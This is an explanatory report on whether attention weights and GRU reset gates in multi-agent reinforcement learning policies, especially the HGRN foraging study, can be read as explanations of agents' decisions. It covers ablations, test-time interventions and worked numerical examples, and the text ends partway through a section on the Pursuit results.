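# Reading graph-attention weights and recurrent reset gates as explanations of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

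## How a policy with graph attention and gated memory works

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Typical applications are routing packets in computer networks and controlling drone fleets. The agents usually store what they have learned in a neural network, which doesn't show why they chose one action over another.

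Some of these networks compute two kinds of number that seem to partly explain an agent's decisions. Graph attention assigns a weight to the information from each nearby agent. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a layer that carries memory from one moment to the next, using gate values to control how old memory enters new calculations. Researchers have interpreted a high weight on a neighbour as a sign that the agent relied on that neighbour, and a high gate value as a sign that it relied on memory. How far these inferences hold depends on what the numbers measure and on what happens to the agents' behaviour when someone alters or removes the part of the network that produces them.

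### Agents on a map

In a simple example, a group of agents forages on a grid map where food appears on random squares. At each time step, every agent receives an observation, such as the contents of the squares around it, and chooses an action, such as moving to the next square. The environment then returns a reward, a number that might be positive for reaching food and negative for going hungry. The policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose its action from what it has observed and received.

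Under partial observability, each agent sees only part of the state of its world, so a single observation is a poor basis for a choice. In *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018), for example, each agent on a map of 30 by 30 squares observed only its own coordinates and the 11 by 11 squares centred on itself. An agent that passed some food three steps ago and can no longer see it needs a record of having passed it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) therefore defines a policy as a mapping from an agent's history of observations and actions to its next action. Policies that depend on only one observation, which Amato calls reactive, can be arbitrarily worse than policies with access to history, though they can also do well when the history contains nothing useful for the decision.

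Many of these systems learn action values. The action value, or Q-value, written $Q(h,a)$, is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then continues with its policy. After each step, the method known as Q-learning corrects its estimate:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $h'$ is the history with the latest action and observation added, the factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate, which includes the actual reward, and the old one. A trained network of this type outputs one Q-value per action, and in the simplest case the agent takes the action with the highest value. A forager's network might output 4.1 for north, 3.9 for east and much less for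 the other two directions, so the forager would go north.

Other systems use two networks: an actor, which holds the policy and chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward during training. This division matters when explaining behaviour, because attention weights inside the critic describe how it arrived at its estimate and play no part in computing the agent's actions.

### From neighbours to a weighted sum

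A forager with a narrow view can partly compensate by receiving information from other agents. To organise this exchange, researchers treat the agents as nodes in a graph, with links (edges) between some of them. In the system of Jiang and colleagues, an edge joins two agents that are close together, either in distance or by some other measure such as communication range, so the graph changes as the agents move. An encoder network first turns agent $i$'s observation into a list of numbers, its feature vector $e_i$, and the agents then share these vectors along the edges.

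An agent may have two neighbours at one step and seven at the next, so the network needs a way of combining any number of vectors into one. Taking the average would do. Attention takes a weighted average instead, and computes the weights afresh from the vectors themselves. In the vocabulary of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper behind the dot-product form of attention used here, three learned matrices produce a query $W_Q e_i$ for the receiving agent, and a key $W_K e_j$ and a value $W_V e_j$ for each sender $j$. The calculation then has three steps:

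$$s_{ij} = (W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K e_j)$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in G_i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

$$g_i = \sum_{j \in G_i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V e_j$$

The first line scores each sender by the dot product of query and key, which many versions also multiply by a constant. The second applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The third adds up the value vectors in those proportions. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is therefore the share, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to one neighbour's information when it sums over its neighbours.

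The set $G_i$ usually contains agent $i$ itself. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) defined the neighbourhood this way in *Graph Attention Networks*, and Jiang and colleagues did the same for agents. The attention weights on an agent's own observation and its neighbours' messages therefore sum to one, so more weight on the messages means less on the observation.

For example, suppose agent A scores itself 0, neighbour B 2 and neighbour C 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which give weights of 0.09 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.24 for C. If C moves out of range, the weight on B rises to 0.88, although B's message and score are the same as before. If B leaves too, A's weight on itself must be 1. The attention weight on an agent can therefore rise or fall over time even if nothing has happened to that agent, so anyone interpreting a plot of these weights needs to know which other agents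 were in range.

Real networks often run several sets of matrices in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own attention weights, so there may be no single number for "the attention on B". The networks also stack layers. After one layer, agent A has received information from its neighbours; after two, it has also received information from its neighbours' neighbours. A second-layer weight on B is therefore partly a weight on information B received from agents that are not A's neighbours. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. Jiang and colleagues feed the features from every earlier layer directly into the part that computes Q-values, so an agent's own observation can affect its decision by a route that its attention weight on itself does not measure.

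What a weight means also depends on the scoring rule. Veličković and colleagues joined the two transformed vectors end to end and passed them through a small learned function, $\text{LeakyReLU}(a^\top[We_i \,\|\, We_j])$, instead of taking a dot product. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that within one head this rule ranks the senders in the same order for every receiver. The score inside the LeakyReLU is the sum of one part that depends on the receiver and one that depends on the sender. Because LeakyReLU never reverses an order, the receiver's part cannot change the ranking, only how sharply the weights concentrate. On the foraging map, if A gives B more weight than it gives C, then every other agent with both in range does too, wherever it is standing and whatever it can see. A reader can therefore learn something about B in general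 from a high weight, but rather little about B's relevance to A. Brody and colleagues reordered the operations so that the ranking can vary with the receiver. It can also vary under the dot-product rule, which multiplies the query and key together.

### What the two gates do

Attention collects information across the map at one moment. To keep information from earlier moments, a network can pass the result to a GRU, as Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Hierarchical Graph Recurrent Networks for Many-Agent Partially Observable Environments*, did in the foraging network HGRN. The GRU holds a memory vector, the hidden state $h$, and at each time step computes a new one from the old one and the current input $x_t$ (here, the output of the attention layers). Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine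 Translation*, introduced the unit with four equations:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t$$

The $W$s and $U$s are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each gate is a vector with one value for each entry of the memory, so a paper that plots "the reset gate" as one line has averaged those values.

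The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old hidden state enters the candidate state $\tilde h_t$, the proposed new memory. The name can mislead, because a lower value means more resetting. When $r_t$ is near 0, the GRU computes the candidate from the current input alone, and when it is near 1, the old hidden state enters in full. The update gate $z_t$ then sets the mix of old hidden state and candidate in the new hidden state, from almost all candidate when $z_t$ is near 0 to almost all old state when it is near 1.

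Old memory can thus reach the new hidden state in two ways. It can go through the candidate, where the reset gate controls it, or the GRU can copy it across directly, where only the update gate controls it. A forager's record of where it saw food could survive for many steps by being copied, even if the reset gate stayed near 0.

Papers differ on what the update gate $z_t$ means. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) swaps $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ in the last equation, so a gate value of 0.9 keeps 10% of the old memory instead of the 90% it keeps in Cho and colleagues' version. The *GRU* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library, follows Cho and colleagues. In the PyTorch forum thread *Possible typo in the documentation for GRU*, a user took that equation for a mistake because it differs from the one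 in Chung and colleagues. Both versions can learn the same things, so the difference matters only when someone interprets the gate values. This report uses the convention of Cho and colleagues throughout.

A smaller discrepancy affects the reset gate. The equation above multiplies the old memory by the gate before the matrix $U$ mixes its entries, but PyTorch applies the gate after the mixing, as $r_t \odot (U h_{t-1})$, for efficiency. (Chung and colleagues attribute this second form to the original GRU, but Cho and colleagues printed the first.) In the first form, one gate value scales what one entry of memory contributes to the entire candidate, whereas in the second it scales what the entire memory contributes to one entry of the candidate. Chung and colleagues found no difference in performance in preliminary experiments. In both forms, a value near 0 keeps old memory out of the candidate,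 so an average over the gate means roughly the same thing, but the value for a single entry means something different in each.

### What a reading claims

A reading is an inference from an internal value, such as an attention weight, to what a policy's decision relied on, such as a neighbour or a memory. The idea dates back to the introduction of graph attention, when Veličković and colleagues described the attention score as the importance of one node's features to another and suggested that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability". More recently, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) describes the weights as the relative contribution of each neighbour.

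The attention weight on B only partly describes B's contribution to the sum $g_i$, because B adds its weight times its value vector, which may be large or close to zero. If B and C both report the same food to the north and send identical value vectors, the sum depends only on their combined weight. The network could then move all of C's weight to B, or the reverse, without changing what the agent does.

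The sum passes through further layers, and the agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the earlier example, north had a Q-value of 4.1 and east had 3.9. A message that adds 2 to every Q-value changes the output a great deal but leaves the action the same, whereas one that lowers north's Q-value by 0.3 sends the agent east. The attention weight is fixed before any of this happens. Similarly, the gates control how the GRU forms the new memory, not what later layers do with it. A reading of the weights or gates may still be correct, but it is a hypothesis. Showing that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually drives the model's output, takes evidence beyond the weight or gate value itself.

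### Two kinds of check

One source of such evidence is component ablation: remove a part of the network, train again and compare the reward. For memory, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, give the comparison an exact form. They train policies in pairs that share the random seed, the environment and the algorithm, one with a recurrent network and one without, and take the difference in mean return $J$ (the total reward per episode):

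$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$$

A statistical test on the paired differences then shows whether recurrent policies reliably do better. In one experiment from *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), the learning agents played alongside partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. An agent can't tell from a single observation where a partner is in its cycle, so memory should help, and recurrent policies did better than policies without memory.

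An ablation shows whether the component improves reward on the task with this training method. It does not examine the original policy, because the network trained without communication is a different network and may have learned to compensate, say by searching the map more systematically. The loss of reward can therefore be small even if the original policy used its neighbours' messages constantly. A large loss shows that communication helped over thousands of steps, but not whether agent A used agent B's message at step 40. The component may also have helped mainly by making training easier.

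The other check is test-time intervention, which means changing an input, connection or internal value of a trained policy and recording how its output changes. For example, a researcher can cut the link from B to A at step 40, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether A still goes north. This addresses the claim that the trained policy used this information at this moment, which is the claim people make when they read weights or gates as explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) applies a family of these tests, called fidelity scores, to attention weights in multi-agent policies.

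An intervention that "removes" a link in a graph network has to specify what removal means. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting the link, after which the softmax redistributes its share, from silencing the message, which leaves the other shares as they were. In the example with weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, deleting C gives A and B weights of 0.12 and 0.88. Silencing C leaves them at 0.09 and 0.67, so the sum points in the same direction as after deletion but is about a quarter shorter. Di Mauro and colleagues do not declare either version correct. For foraging agents there seems to be a case for deletion, since neighbours constantly move in and out of range and the policy has encountered such situations in training. It has probably never received a sum with a quarter of the weight missing, and an odd response to such an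 unfamiliar input is weak evidence about how the policy normally works.

Some researchers address this problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model on altered graphs before scoring an explanation. Retraining makes the altered graphs familiar, but it also makes the check more like an ablation, because it tests the retrained model instead of the one whose weights were read.

Tessera and colleagues distinguish beneficial memory, which produces higher returns, from active memory, which influences decisions. To test whether memory is active, they measure how much information the hidden state adds about the action once the current observation is known. They compute this from recorded behaviour, without any interventions. In many of the scenarios they audited, memory was active but not beneficial. The policies' actions depended on history, but policies without memory achieved returns just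 as high.

In a network with both components, memory can also affect the result of cutting a link. Suppose B sent A a message about food at step 38 and A's GRU stored it. At step 40, A may head for that food even though its attention weight on B is low and cutting the link changes nothing. Testing whether A relied on B would require cutting the link from the moment the two came into range, or cutting it at step 40 and also erasing A's memory.

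## A foraging example that reads attention weights and reset gates together

In the 2021 paper that introduced HGRN, Ye and colleagues at Zhejiang University set up an encounter much like the one between A and B. They steered one forager past two others and recorded its attention weights and mean reset gate along the way. They concluded that the forager first drew on the neighbour that could see the most food, then stored what it received and relied increasingly on that memory. They spend only a paragraph on this, but they interpret both numbers in the same network over the same few time steps, so a reader can check each inference against the network's design.

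### From observation to action in HGRN

HGRN stands for hierarchical graph recurrent network. All agents of the same kind run copies of one network with the same parameters, and differ only in what they observe, receive and remember. At each time step, the calculation for agent $i$ goes as follows:

1. A small feed-forward encoder turns the agent's observation into its feature vector $e_i$.
2. The first attention layer, which uses the dot-product rule, outputs a weighted sum $g_i^{(1)}$.
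3. The second attention layer does the same with the outputs of the first, giving $g_i^{(2)}$.
4. A GRU combines the result with the agent's hidden state to form a new hidden state.
5. A linear layer turns the new hidden state into one Q-value per action.

The word "hierarchical" refers to tasks with several kinds of agent. One of the games in the paper has 20 hunters, which collect treasure, and 10 banks, which store it. In such a game each agent computes a separate softmax for each kind of neighbour. If $C^k$ is the set of agents of kind $k$, the weight on neighbour $j$ of that kind is

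$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W^k_K e_j)\cdot(W_Q e_i)\big)}{\sum_{m \in G_i \cap C^k}\exp\big((W^k_K e_m)\cdot(W_Q e_i)\big)}$$

The layer then concatenates the weighted sums for the different kinds and passes the result through a linear map. The weights sum to 1 within each kind, so a weight of 0.5 on one of two banks can't be compared directly with a weight of 0.2 on one of five hunters. This problem doesn't arise in the foraging game, because all the agents are of one kind and the layer reduces to ordinary graph attention.

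Ye and colleagues adapted both the layer and the practice of reading its weights from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network* (Ryu, Shin and Park, 2020). That paper's abstract lists, as one of the method's benefits, that the attention layers let people interpret the learned strategies.

Skip connections carry information around the two attention layers. A later paper by the group, *Space-Air-Ground Integrated Mobile Crowdsensing for Partially Observable Data Collection* (2022), uses a closely related network for drones that collect data, and writes these connections out as a formula. The GRU's input there is

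$$x_i = \big[\,e_i \,\|\, g_i^{(1)} \,\|\, g_i^{(2)}\,\big]$$

so the agent's own encoded observation also reaches the GRU directly.

Because the GRU comes after the attention layers, it stores combined information from the agent and its neighbours. Ye and colleagues present this as their novelty over earlier policies with recurrent memory. An HGRN agent can therefore remember something that only a neighbour saw. However, the hidden state does not feed back into the attention layers, which work on encoded current observations.

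The last step is the choice of action. In Soft-HGRN, the version of the system based on Q-values, the agent picks actions at random with probabilities that depend on those values:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(Q(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q(b)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice of action is. When $\tau$ is small, the agent almost always picks the action with the highest Q-value, and when it is large, the probabilities are nearly equal. During training, the method adjusts $\tau$ to bring the policy's average randomness to a preset target. A second version, SAC-HGRN, trains a separate actor alongside the critic. In Soft-HGRN, the network that contains the attention weights also determines the action probabilities, so the weights are at least part of the computation that produces the agent's behaviour, unlike weights in a separate critic.

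### The Surviving game

The encounter takes place in a game called Surviving, in which 100 agents share a large map with limited food. Each agent sees only a small part of the map, so exploring together helps them, but once they find food they compete to occupy it before they starve. Ye and colleagues call this a moral dilemma. When an agent eats the food in one place, new food appears at a random location elsewhere.

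They credit the game to Jiang and colleagues, who also tested agents on a food dilemma called jungle. Jungle had 20 agents and 12 stationary pieces of food, and agents received a larger reward for attacking each other than for eating. Jiang and colleagues judged cooperation by rewards and the number of attacks, and reported that their agents mostly chose nearby food and seldom hurt each other.

Food in Surviving moves, which probably limits how long a memory of its location stays useful. With 100 hungry agents on the map, a record of where food was twenty steps ago is probably out of date, but one from two steps ago may still be useful, especially if it came from a neighbour that has since gone out of range. Ye and colleagues judged memory less necessary in Surviving than in two of their other games because the food disappears so quickly. If agents in this game use memory at all, they probably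 use it over short periods, and the encounter that Ye and colleagues staged lasts only a few time steps.

### Agent 0 passes two neighbours

For the case study, Ye and colleagues controlled one forager, agent 0, and made it pass agents 1 and 2. They plotted agent 0's attention weights, which they describe as the predicted importance of each agent's information to it. They also plotted the mean value of its reset gate, which they describe as controlling the weight of historical features in the GRU's output.

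At time 2, agent 1 received the highest attention weight and could see the most food of the agents involved. Over the next two steps, while agent 0 was connected to its neighbours, it shifted its attention towards itself, and the mean of the reset gate rose quickly.

Ye and colleagues interpret the three observations with different degrees of confidence. They present the high weight on agent 1 as the network's success in picking out the most useful neighbour. They suggest that the weight may have shifted towards agent 0 itself because the network had by then stored the neighbours' information well. They state without hedging that the rise in the reset gate means the model "relies more on its memory to make the decision".

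The combined interpretation is that agent 1 reports food, agent 0 stores the report, and agent 0 then needs agent 1 less because it can consult its own memory.

### What speaks for this interpretation

The sequence makes sense for the task. A neighbour that sees a lot of food has useful information to share, and a forager that has learned where the food is has less reason to keep listening. The network could instead have spread its attention evenly over the three agents or given the most to agent 2. But with only three agents, the highest weight would fall on agent 1 about one time in three even if the weights had nothing to do with food. The match is encouraging, but it would take quite a few such encounters to rule out luck.

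The dot-product scoring rule also permits this interpretation, because it lets the ranking of neighbours depend on which agent receives the messages. The high weight on agent 1 could therefore reflect what agent 0 in particular needed at that moment. But every forager wants food, so the network could equally have learned to give a high weight to any agent with a lot of food in view, whichever agent is receiving. Distinguishing these explanations would require the weights that other agents gave agent 1 at the same step.

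The reset gate and the agent's attention to itself rose together at the moment the proposed sequence requires, which is some evidence for that sequence. The two are computed from different learned matrices, so the algebra does not force them to rise together. The evidence is weaker than two independent measurements would be, because the reset gate takes the output of the attention layers as one of its inputs. Neighbours coming into range change that output, so both curves may reflect the same event.

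The staging also helps with interpretation. Because Ye and colleagues chose the path, they knew which neighbour was most useful and when the agents would meet. In an ordinary episode with 100 agents moving at once, it would be much harder to say what a good policy should attend to.

### Why stored information cannot have shifted the attention

The attention weights at time 3 depend only on what agent 0 and the agents around it observe at time 3, since the hidden state has no connection back to the attention layers. This is a difficulty for Ye and colleagues' suggestion that agent 0 may have paid more attention to itself because its memory already held the neighbours' information.

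In many episodes, memory could still affect later attention indirectly by influencing the agent's action, which changes its position and therefore what it observes. That was also impossible here, because Ye and colleagues chose agent 0's moves. If someone had erased agent 0's hidden state at time 2 and replayed the episode with the same moves and random draws, the attention weights at times 3 and 4 would have been identical. The successful storage of a message therefore did not cause the shift in this episode.

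A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, because training adjusts the attention layers and the GRU together over many encounters. Certain observations, such as a neighbour very close by, may usually occur a few steps after the two agents have come into range, when the GRU has typically stored the useful part of the message. Training could then have produced attention layers that give the neighbour less weight whenever such observations occur. The shift would reflect what memory usually contains in those situations, and it would occur even if the memory were empty on this occasion.

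A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve memory, is that agent 0 begins to see the same squares as its neighbours as it approaches them. With the 11 by 11 views that Jiang and colleagues used, two agents in the same row share 3 of the 11 columns in each view when they are 8 squares apart, and 9 when they are 2 squares apart. If the food that agent 1 reported at time 2 has come into agent 0's own view by time 4, agent 0's observation has become as informative as the message, and we would expect agent 0 to put a higher weight on itself. The weights alone cannot distinguish this from the weaker version of the memory explanation. Checking the agents' views at each step would help, as would repeating the encounter with agent 0 kept at the edge of communication range, where the views overlap less.

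The reset gate is better suited than the attention weight to reflect memory, because it takes the old hidden state as an input and could in principle respond to a stored message. But it also depends on the current input, so it could rise for the same reason the attention weight did. Even a high reset gate need not mean reliance on memory, because the update gate controls a separate path for old memory.

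### One episode and no recorded decision

The reading is supposed to explain how the agent makes decisions, but agent 0 makes none in the case study. Ye and colleagues imposed its path, so its moves don't show what the network would have done. The network still computes Q-values at each step, and these would have shown which action had the highest value and whether that action changed as the reset gate rose. The paper reports the weights and the gate but not the Q-values. The action with the highest Q-value may therefore have been the same at times 2, 3 and 4, and may have been the same even with no neighbours and no memory.

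An imposed path might also put the agent in situations its own policy would have avoided, giving the GRU a history unlike those in training. This is probably a minor problem over two or three steps, but it is another reason to check for the same pattern in episodes where the agent moves freely.

The evidence also comes from a single encounter. When Ye and colleagues compared the rewards of different systems, they averaged over 2,000 test episodes and repeated each training run three times. They report no similar measure for the case study, such as the share of encounters in which the neighbour with the most food gets the highest weight. They call the case study an intuitive example of a special situation, and it works as an illustration. But one paragraph about one encounter is limited support for the abstract's claim that the experiments demonstrate interpretability.

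The reset-gate curve is also ambiguous because it averages over all the gate's entries. If the mean rises from 0.4 to 0.6, every entry may have risen by 0.2, or a fifth of them may have jumped from 0 to 1 while the rest stayed the same. In the second case, the interpretation depends on what those entries of memory contain. They might hold the location of the food, or something that the final layer hardly uses to compute the Q-values.

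The attention curves have a similar problem, since the network has two attention layers and Ye and colleagues do not say which one they plotted. The choice matters, because a second-layer weight on agent 1 also covers what agent 1 received from others. If $\alpha$ stands for the weights of the first layer and $\beta$ for those of the second, then agent 1's observation has a share in agent 0's second sum of

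$$\sum_j \beta_{0j}\,\alpha_{j1}$$

leaving aside the value matrices and any other processing between the layers. Say that in the second layer agent 0 gives weights of 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to agent 1 and 0.2 to agent 2. In the first layer, these three agents give agent 1's observation weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The share is then 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.02, or 0.14. A plot of the second layer would show a weight of 0.6 on agent 1, although most of what came through agent 1 was information about what other agents saw.

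The skip connections make the shift towards agent 0 especially hard to interpret. If HGRN joins the vectors as the group's 2022 paper describes, agent 0's own observation was already going straight to the GRU at time 2, when most of the attention was on agent 1. The later rise in agent 0's weight on itself changed the two weighted sums, but it doesn't mean that the agent had begun to use its own observation, or even that this observation now had more effect on the Q-values.

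### How the largest weight can have the smallest effect

Even with one attention layer, no skip connections and no memory, the neighbour with the highest weight may have little influence on the action. In an invented example, a forager chooses between north and east after receiving messages from neighbours B, C and D, with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, it gives no weight to itself, and the gap between the two Q-values, $Q(\text{north}) - Q(\text{east})$, is the weighted average of the gaps that each message would produce alone.

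B sees more food than anyone else, but the food lies in both directions, so B's message pushes the gap up by only 0.1. C sees food to the north and pushes the gap up by 1.0. D sees a large amount to the east and pushes it down by 2.0. The gap is

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times (-2.0) = 0.16$$

and the forager prefers north. Now delete each neighbour in turn and let the softmax redistribute its share among the other two. Without B, for example, the weights on C and D become 0.75 and 0.25, and the gap becomes 0.75 − 0.50, or 0.25.

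| Neighbour deleted | Its weight | Its push on the gap | New gap | Change | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | +0.09 | north |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.36 | east |
| D | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.40 | +0.24 | north |

B has the highest weight, but deleting it changes the gap least. C has half of B's weight, but deleting it changes the gap four times as much, and C is the only neighbour whose absence would send the forager east. Deleting D also changes the gap more than deleting B does, although a reader of the plot might dismiss D's small weight.

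If the forager samples its action as Soft-HGRN does, with a temperature of 0.2 and only these two actions available, it goes north 69% of the time when all three neighbours are present. It goes north 78% of the time without B, 27% without C and 88% without D.

A general formula shows where the mismatch comes from. Write $\Delta$ for the gap with all neighbours present and $d_j$ for the push from neighbour $j$. Deleting $j$ changes the gap by

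$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,\big(\Delta - d_j\big)$$

The first factor grows with the attention weight. The second is the distance between this neighbour's push and the weighted average of all the pushes, which the attention weight does not directly measure. B's push of 0.1 is close to the average of 0.16, so deleting B changes the gap only slightly. The gap rises, even though B's message on its own favours north, because B's push is below the average. If all three pushes had been equally far from the average, the effects would have had the same order as the weights.

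If each neighbour's message is silenced instead of the neighbour being deleted, and the other weights stay the same, the gap becomes 0.10 without B's message, −0.14 without C's and 0.36 without D's. The order of the effects is the same, and again only the loss of C changes the preferred action.

In a real HGRN agent, the weighted sum goes through the GRU before it affects the Q-values, so the effect of one message can depend on the other messages and on the agent's memory. This makes it even harder to infer a message's effect from its weight. The example also bears on the reading of agent 0, in which agent 1 was judged important because it could see the most food. A neighbour can see a lot of food without its message helping an agent choose a direction. If agent 1 saw food on all sides, it could have received the highest weight at time 2 without affecting agent 0's choice of direction.

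Because Ye and colleagues staged the encounter, they could easily have swapped the food near agents 1 and 2 and checked whether the highest attention weight moved to agent 2. They could also have deleted each neighbour at time 2, or erased the hidden state at time 4, and compared the Q-values before and after.

### Whether later work adds more cases

The HGRN paper refers readers to an appendix for a further interpretability study. It describes one case there as similar in set-up to that of agent 0, but that case is about the random choice of actions, specifically when the agent explores and when it exploits what it has found. It concerns the temperature and the action probabilities, not what attention weights or gates mean.

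*Soft-HGRNs*, the journal version by Ren, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), still states in its abstract that the experiments demonstrate interpretability. Its supplement lists mathematical derivations, game details, training settings, learning curves and a comparison of communication structures, but no further reading of weights or gates. The group also developed a related network with graph attention and a GRU for drones that provide communication coverage. *Multi-UAV Navigation for Partially Observable Communication Coverage by Graph Reinforcement Learning* presents this network, and its abstract also includes interpretability among the properties that the simulations demonstrate.

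The 2022 paper on data-collecting drones reports a kind of experiment that the case study lacked, in which the researchers interfered with the communication of trained policies. It does not interpret weights or gates. The researchers trained one version of the network with reliable links and another in which each link failed half the time. They then tested both at failure rates from 0 to 1, where a rate of 1 means that no drones can communicate. They used a combined score for coverage, fairness and energy use, on which the full system reached about 0.89 in the main comparison. Between failure rates of 0 and 1, the version trained with reliable links lost 0.19 points and the other lost about 0.05.

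The two versions share an architecture, and a drone in either could give a neighbour a weight of 0.6. But one policy depended much more on neighbours' messages than the other did, which became clear only after a change to the links.

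## What happened when communication or memory was removed from the same network

Ye and colleagues trained versions of the network without communication or without the GRU and compared their rewards. Nobody cut links in the trained network that produced the curves for agent 0. If foragers draw on their neighbours and then on their memory, agents trained without either one should do worse.

The comparison covers three games and both versions of the system, Soft-HGRN and SAC-HGRN. In the first game, 20 drones serve as mobile base stations for people on the ground. The second game is Surviving. In the third, Pursuit, 25 predators learn to trap 50 prey by working with nearby teammates to close them in. Each score in the table is the mean reward per episode over 2,000 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

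| Version | Drone base stations | Surviving | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-HGRN, full | 4051 ± 75 | 194 ± 41 | 6840 ± 20 |
| Soft-HGRN without communication | 3751 ± 59 | −118 ± 90 | 7138 ± 96 |
| Soft-HGRN without the GRU | 2935 ± 134 | −26 ± 61 | 5649 ± 166 |
| SAC-HGRN, full | 4072 ± 77 | 325 ± 48 | 7033 ± 55 |
| SAC-HGRN without communication | 3580 ± 75 | −36 ± 63 | 7183 ± 77 |
| SAC-HGRN without the GRU | 3052 ± 22 | 141 ± 13 | 5797 ± 36 |

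Removing the GRU lowered the reward in every case. Removing communication lowered it in the drone game and in Surviving but raised it in Pursuit. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the ablations "prove the function and necessity of each component". The abstract of the journal version, *Soft-HGRNs*, leaves that sentence out.

### A mislabelled baseline

Ye and colleagues also report scores for several earlier systems, including Jiang and colleagues' DGN. Ye and colleagues equate DGN with "Soft-HGRN - G - S", which appears to be a slip. In the key to their table, G stands for communication, R for the GRU and S for the stochastic policy, so the label describes a system without communication. But DGN agents exchange information through attention, and Ye and colleagues gave their copy of DGN two attention layers much like HGRN's. DGN lacks a GRU, so the label should have been "Soft-HGRN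 - R - S".

Despite the slip, the rows of the table are probably the right way round, because Ye and colleagues' discussion matches the key. They describe large losses without the GRU in the drone game and Pursuit, and the best Pursuit score without communication. If G meant the GRU in the table too, the predators in Pursuit would do better without memory and much worse without communication.

A later ablation by an overlapping team is also consistent with the key. In *Scalable and Transferable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Mixed Cooperative–Competitive Environments*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) trained drones to scout points on a map. The share of points covered fell from 0.466 to 0.349 (25%) without the GRU and to 0.412 (12%) without communication. Similarly, if the key is right, HGRN's drones lost 25 to 28% of their reward without the GRU and 7 to 12% without communication.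 In the 2022 paper's table, "Without G" does mean without the GRU, which may be where the slip came from.

### Surviving, the game of the case study

In Surviving, Soft-HGRN lost 312 points without communication and 220 without the GRU, while SAC-HGRN lost 361 and 184. Each gap is more than three times the larger of the two standard deviations involved, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Communication and memory are both useful in this game, and the reading of agent 0 requires at least that. If foragers had done just as well without messages, training would have been unlikely to make agent 0 rely on agent 1.

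The results of removing memory support the paper's interpretation less well. Ye and colleagues interpret a rising reset gate in Surviving as growing reliance on memory, but they also write that the loss from removing the GRU is "not that obvious" in that game compared with the other two. Rewards are hard to compare across games because each game has its own scale. A rough solution is to express each loss as a share of the gap between the full Soft-HGRN and DQN, a baseline with neither communication nor memory. Removing the GRU lowers the reward by 64% of that gap in the drone game, 65% in Pursuit and 3% in Surviving.

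These findings are compatible, because a forager may use its memory for two steps after every encounter and still gain little from it overall. Audits of other games have also found memory that influences actions without improving returns. Still, a case study in Pursuit or the drone game would have examined the reset gate in a setting where memory clearly affects the outcome.

The figure of 3% may also understate how much the foragers use memory. In Surviving, DQN, which has neither communication nor memory, scored −7453, whereas either component alone brings the score close to zero. The two seem largely able to replace each other. DGN, which has communication but no memory, scored −286, more than 7,000 points above DQN, but adding communication to a network that already had memory raised the score by only about 300 points. Perhaps a forager without messages can manage by remembering where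 it has been, and one without memory can manage on fresh reports from its neighbours. If so, the full network might use both heavily, and removing either would still lower the score only slightly, because the retrained network makes more use of the other.

The evidence for this is indirect because Ye and colleagues did not train a Soft-HGRN with both components removed, and the two baselines also differ from it by using deterministic policies. The kind of communication evidently matters too. The CommNet baseline, which gives every agent an average of all agents' information, scored −7511, no better than DQN.

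### Pursuit, where communication lowered the reward

Without communication, Soft-HGRN scored 298 points higher in Pursuit and SAC-HGRN scored 150 higher. With only three training runs per version, a two-sample t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p-values of roughly 0.03 and 0.06, so the second gain on its own could be chance. But both scores rose, and the baselines show a similar pattern. DGN is roughly DQN with attention layers added, yet it scored 4552, which is 455 points lower than DQN.

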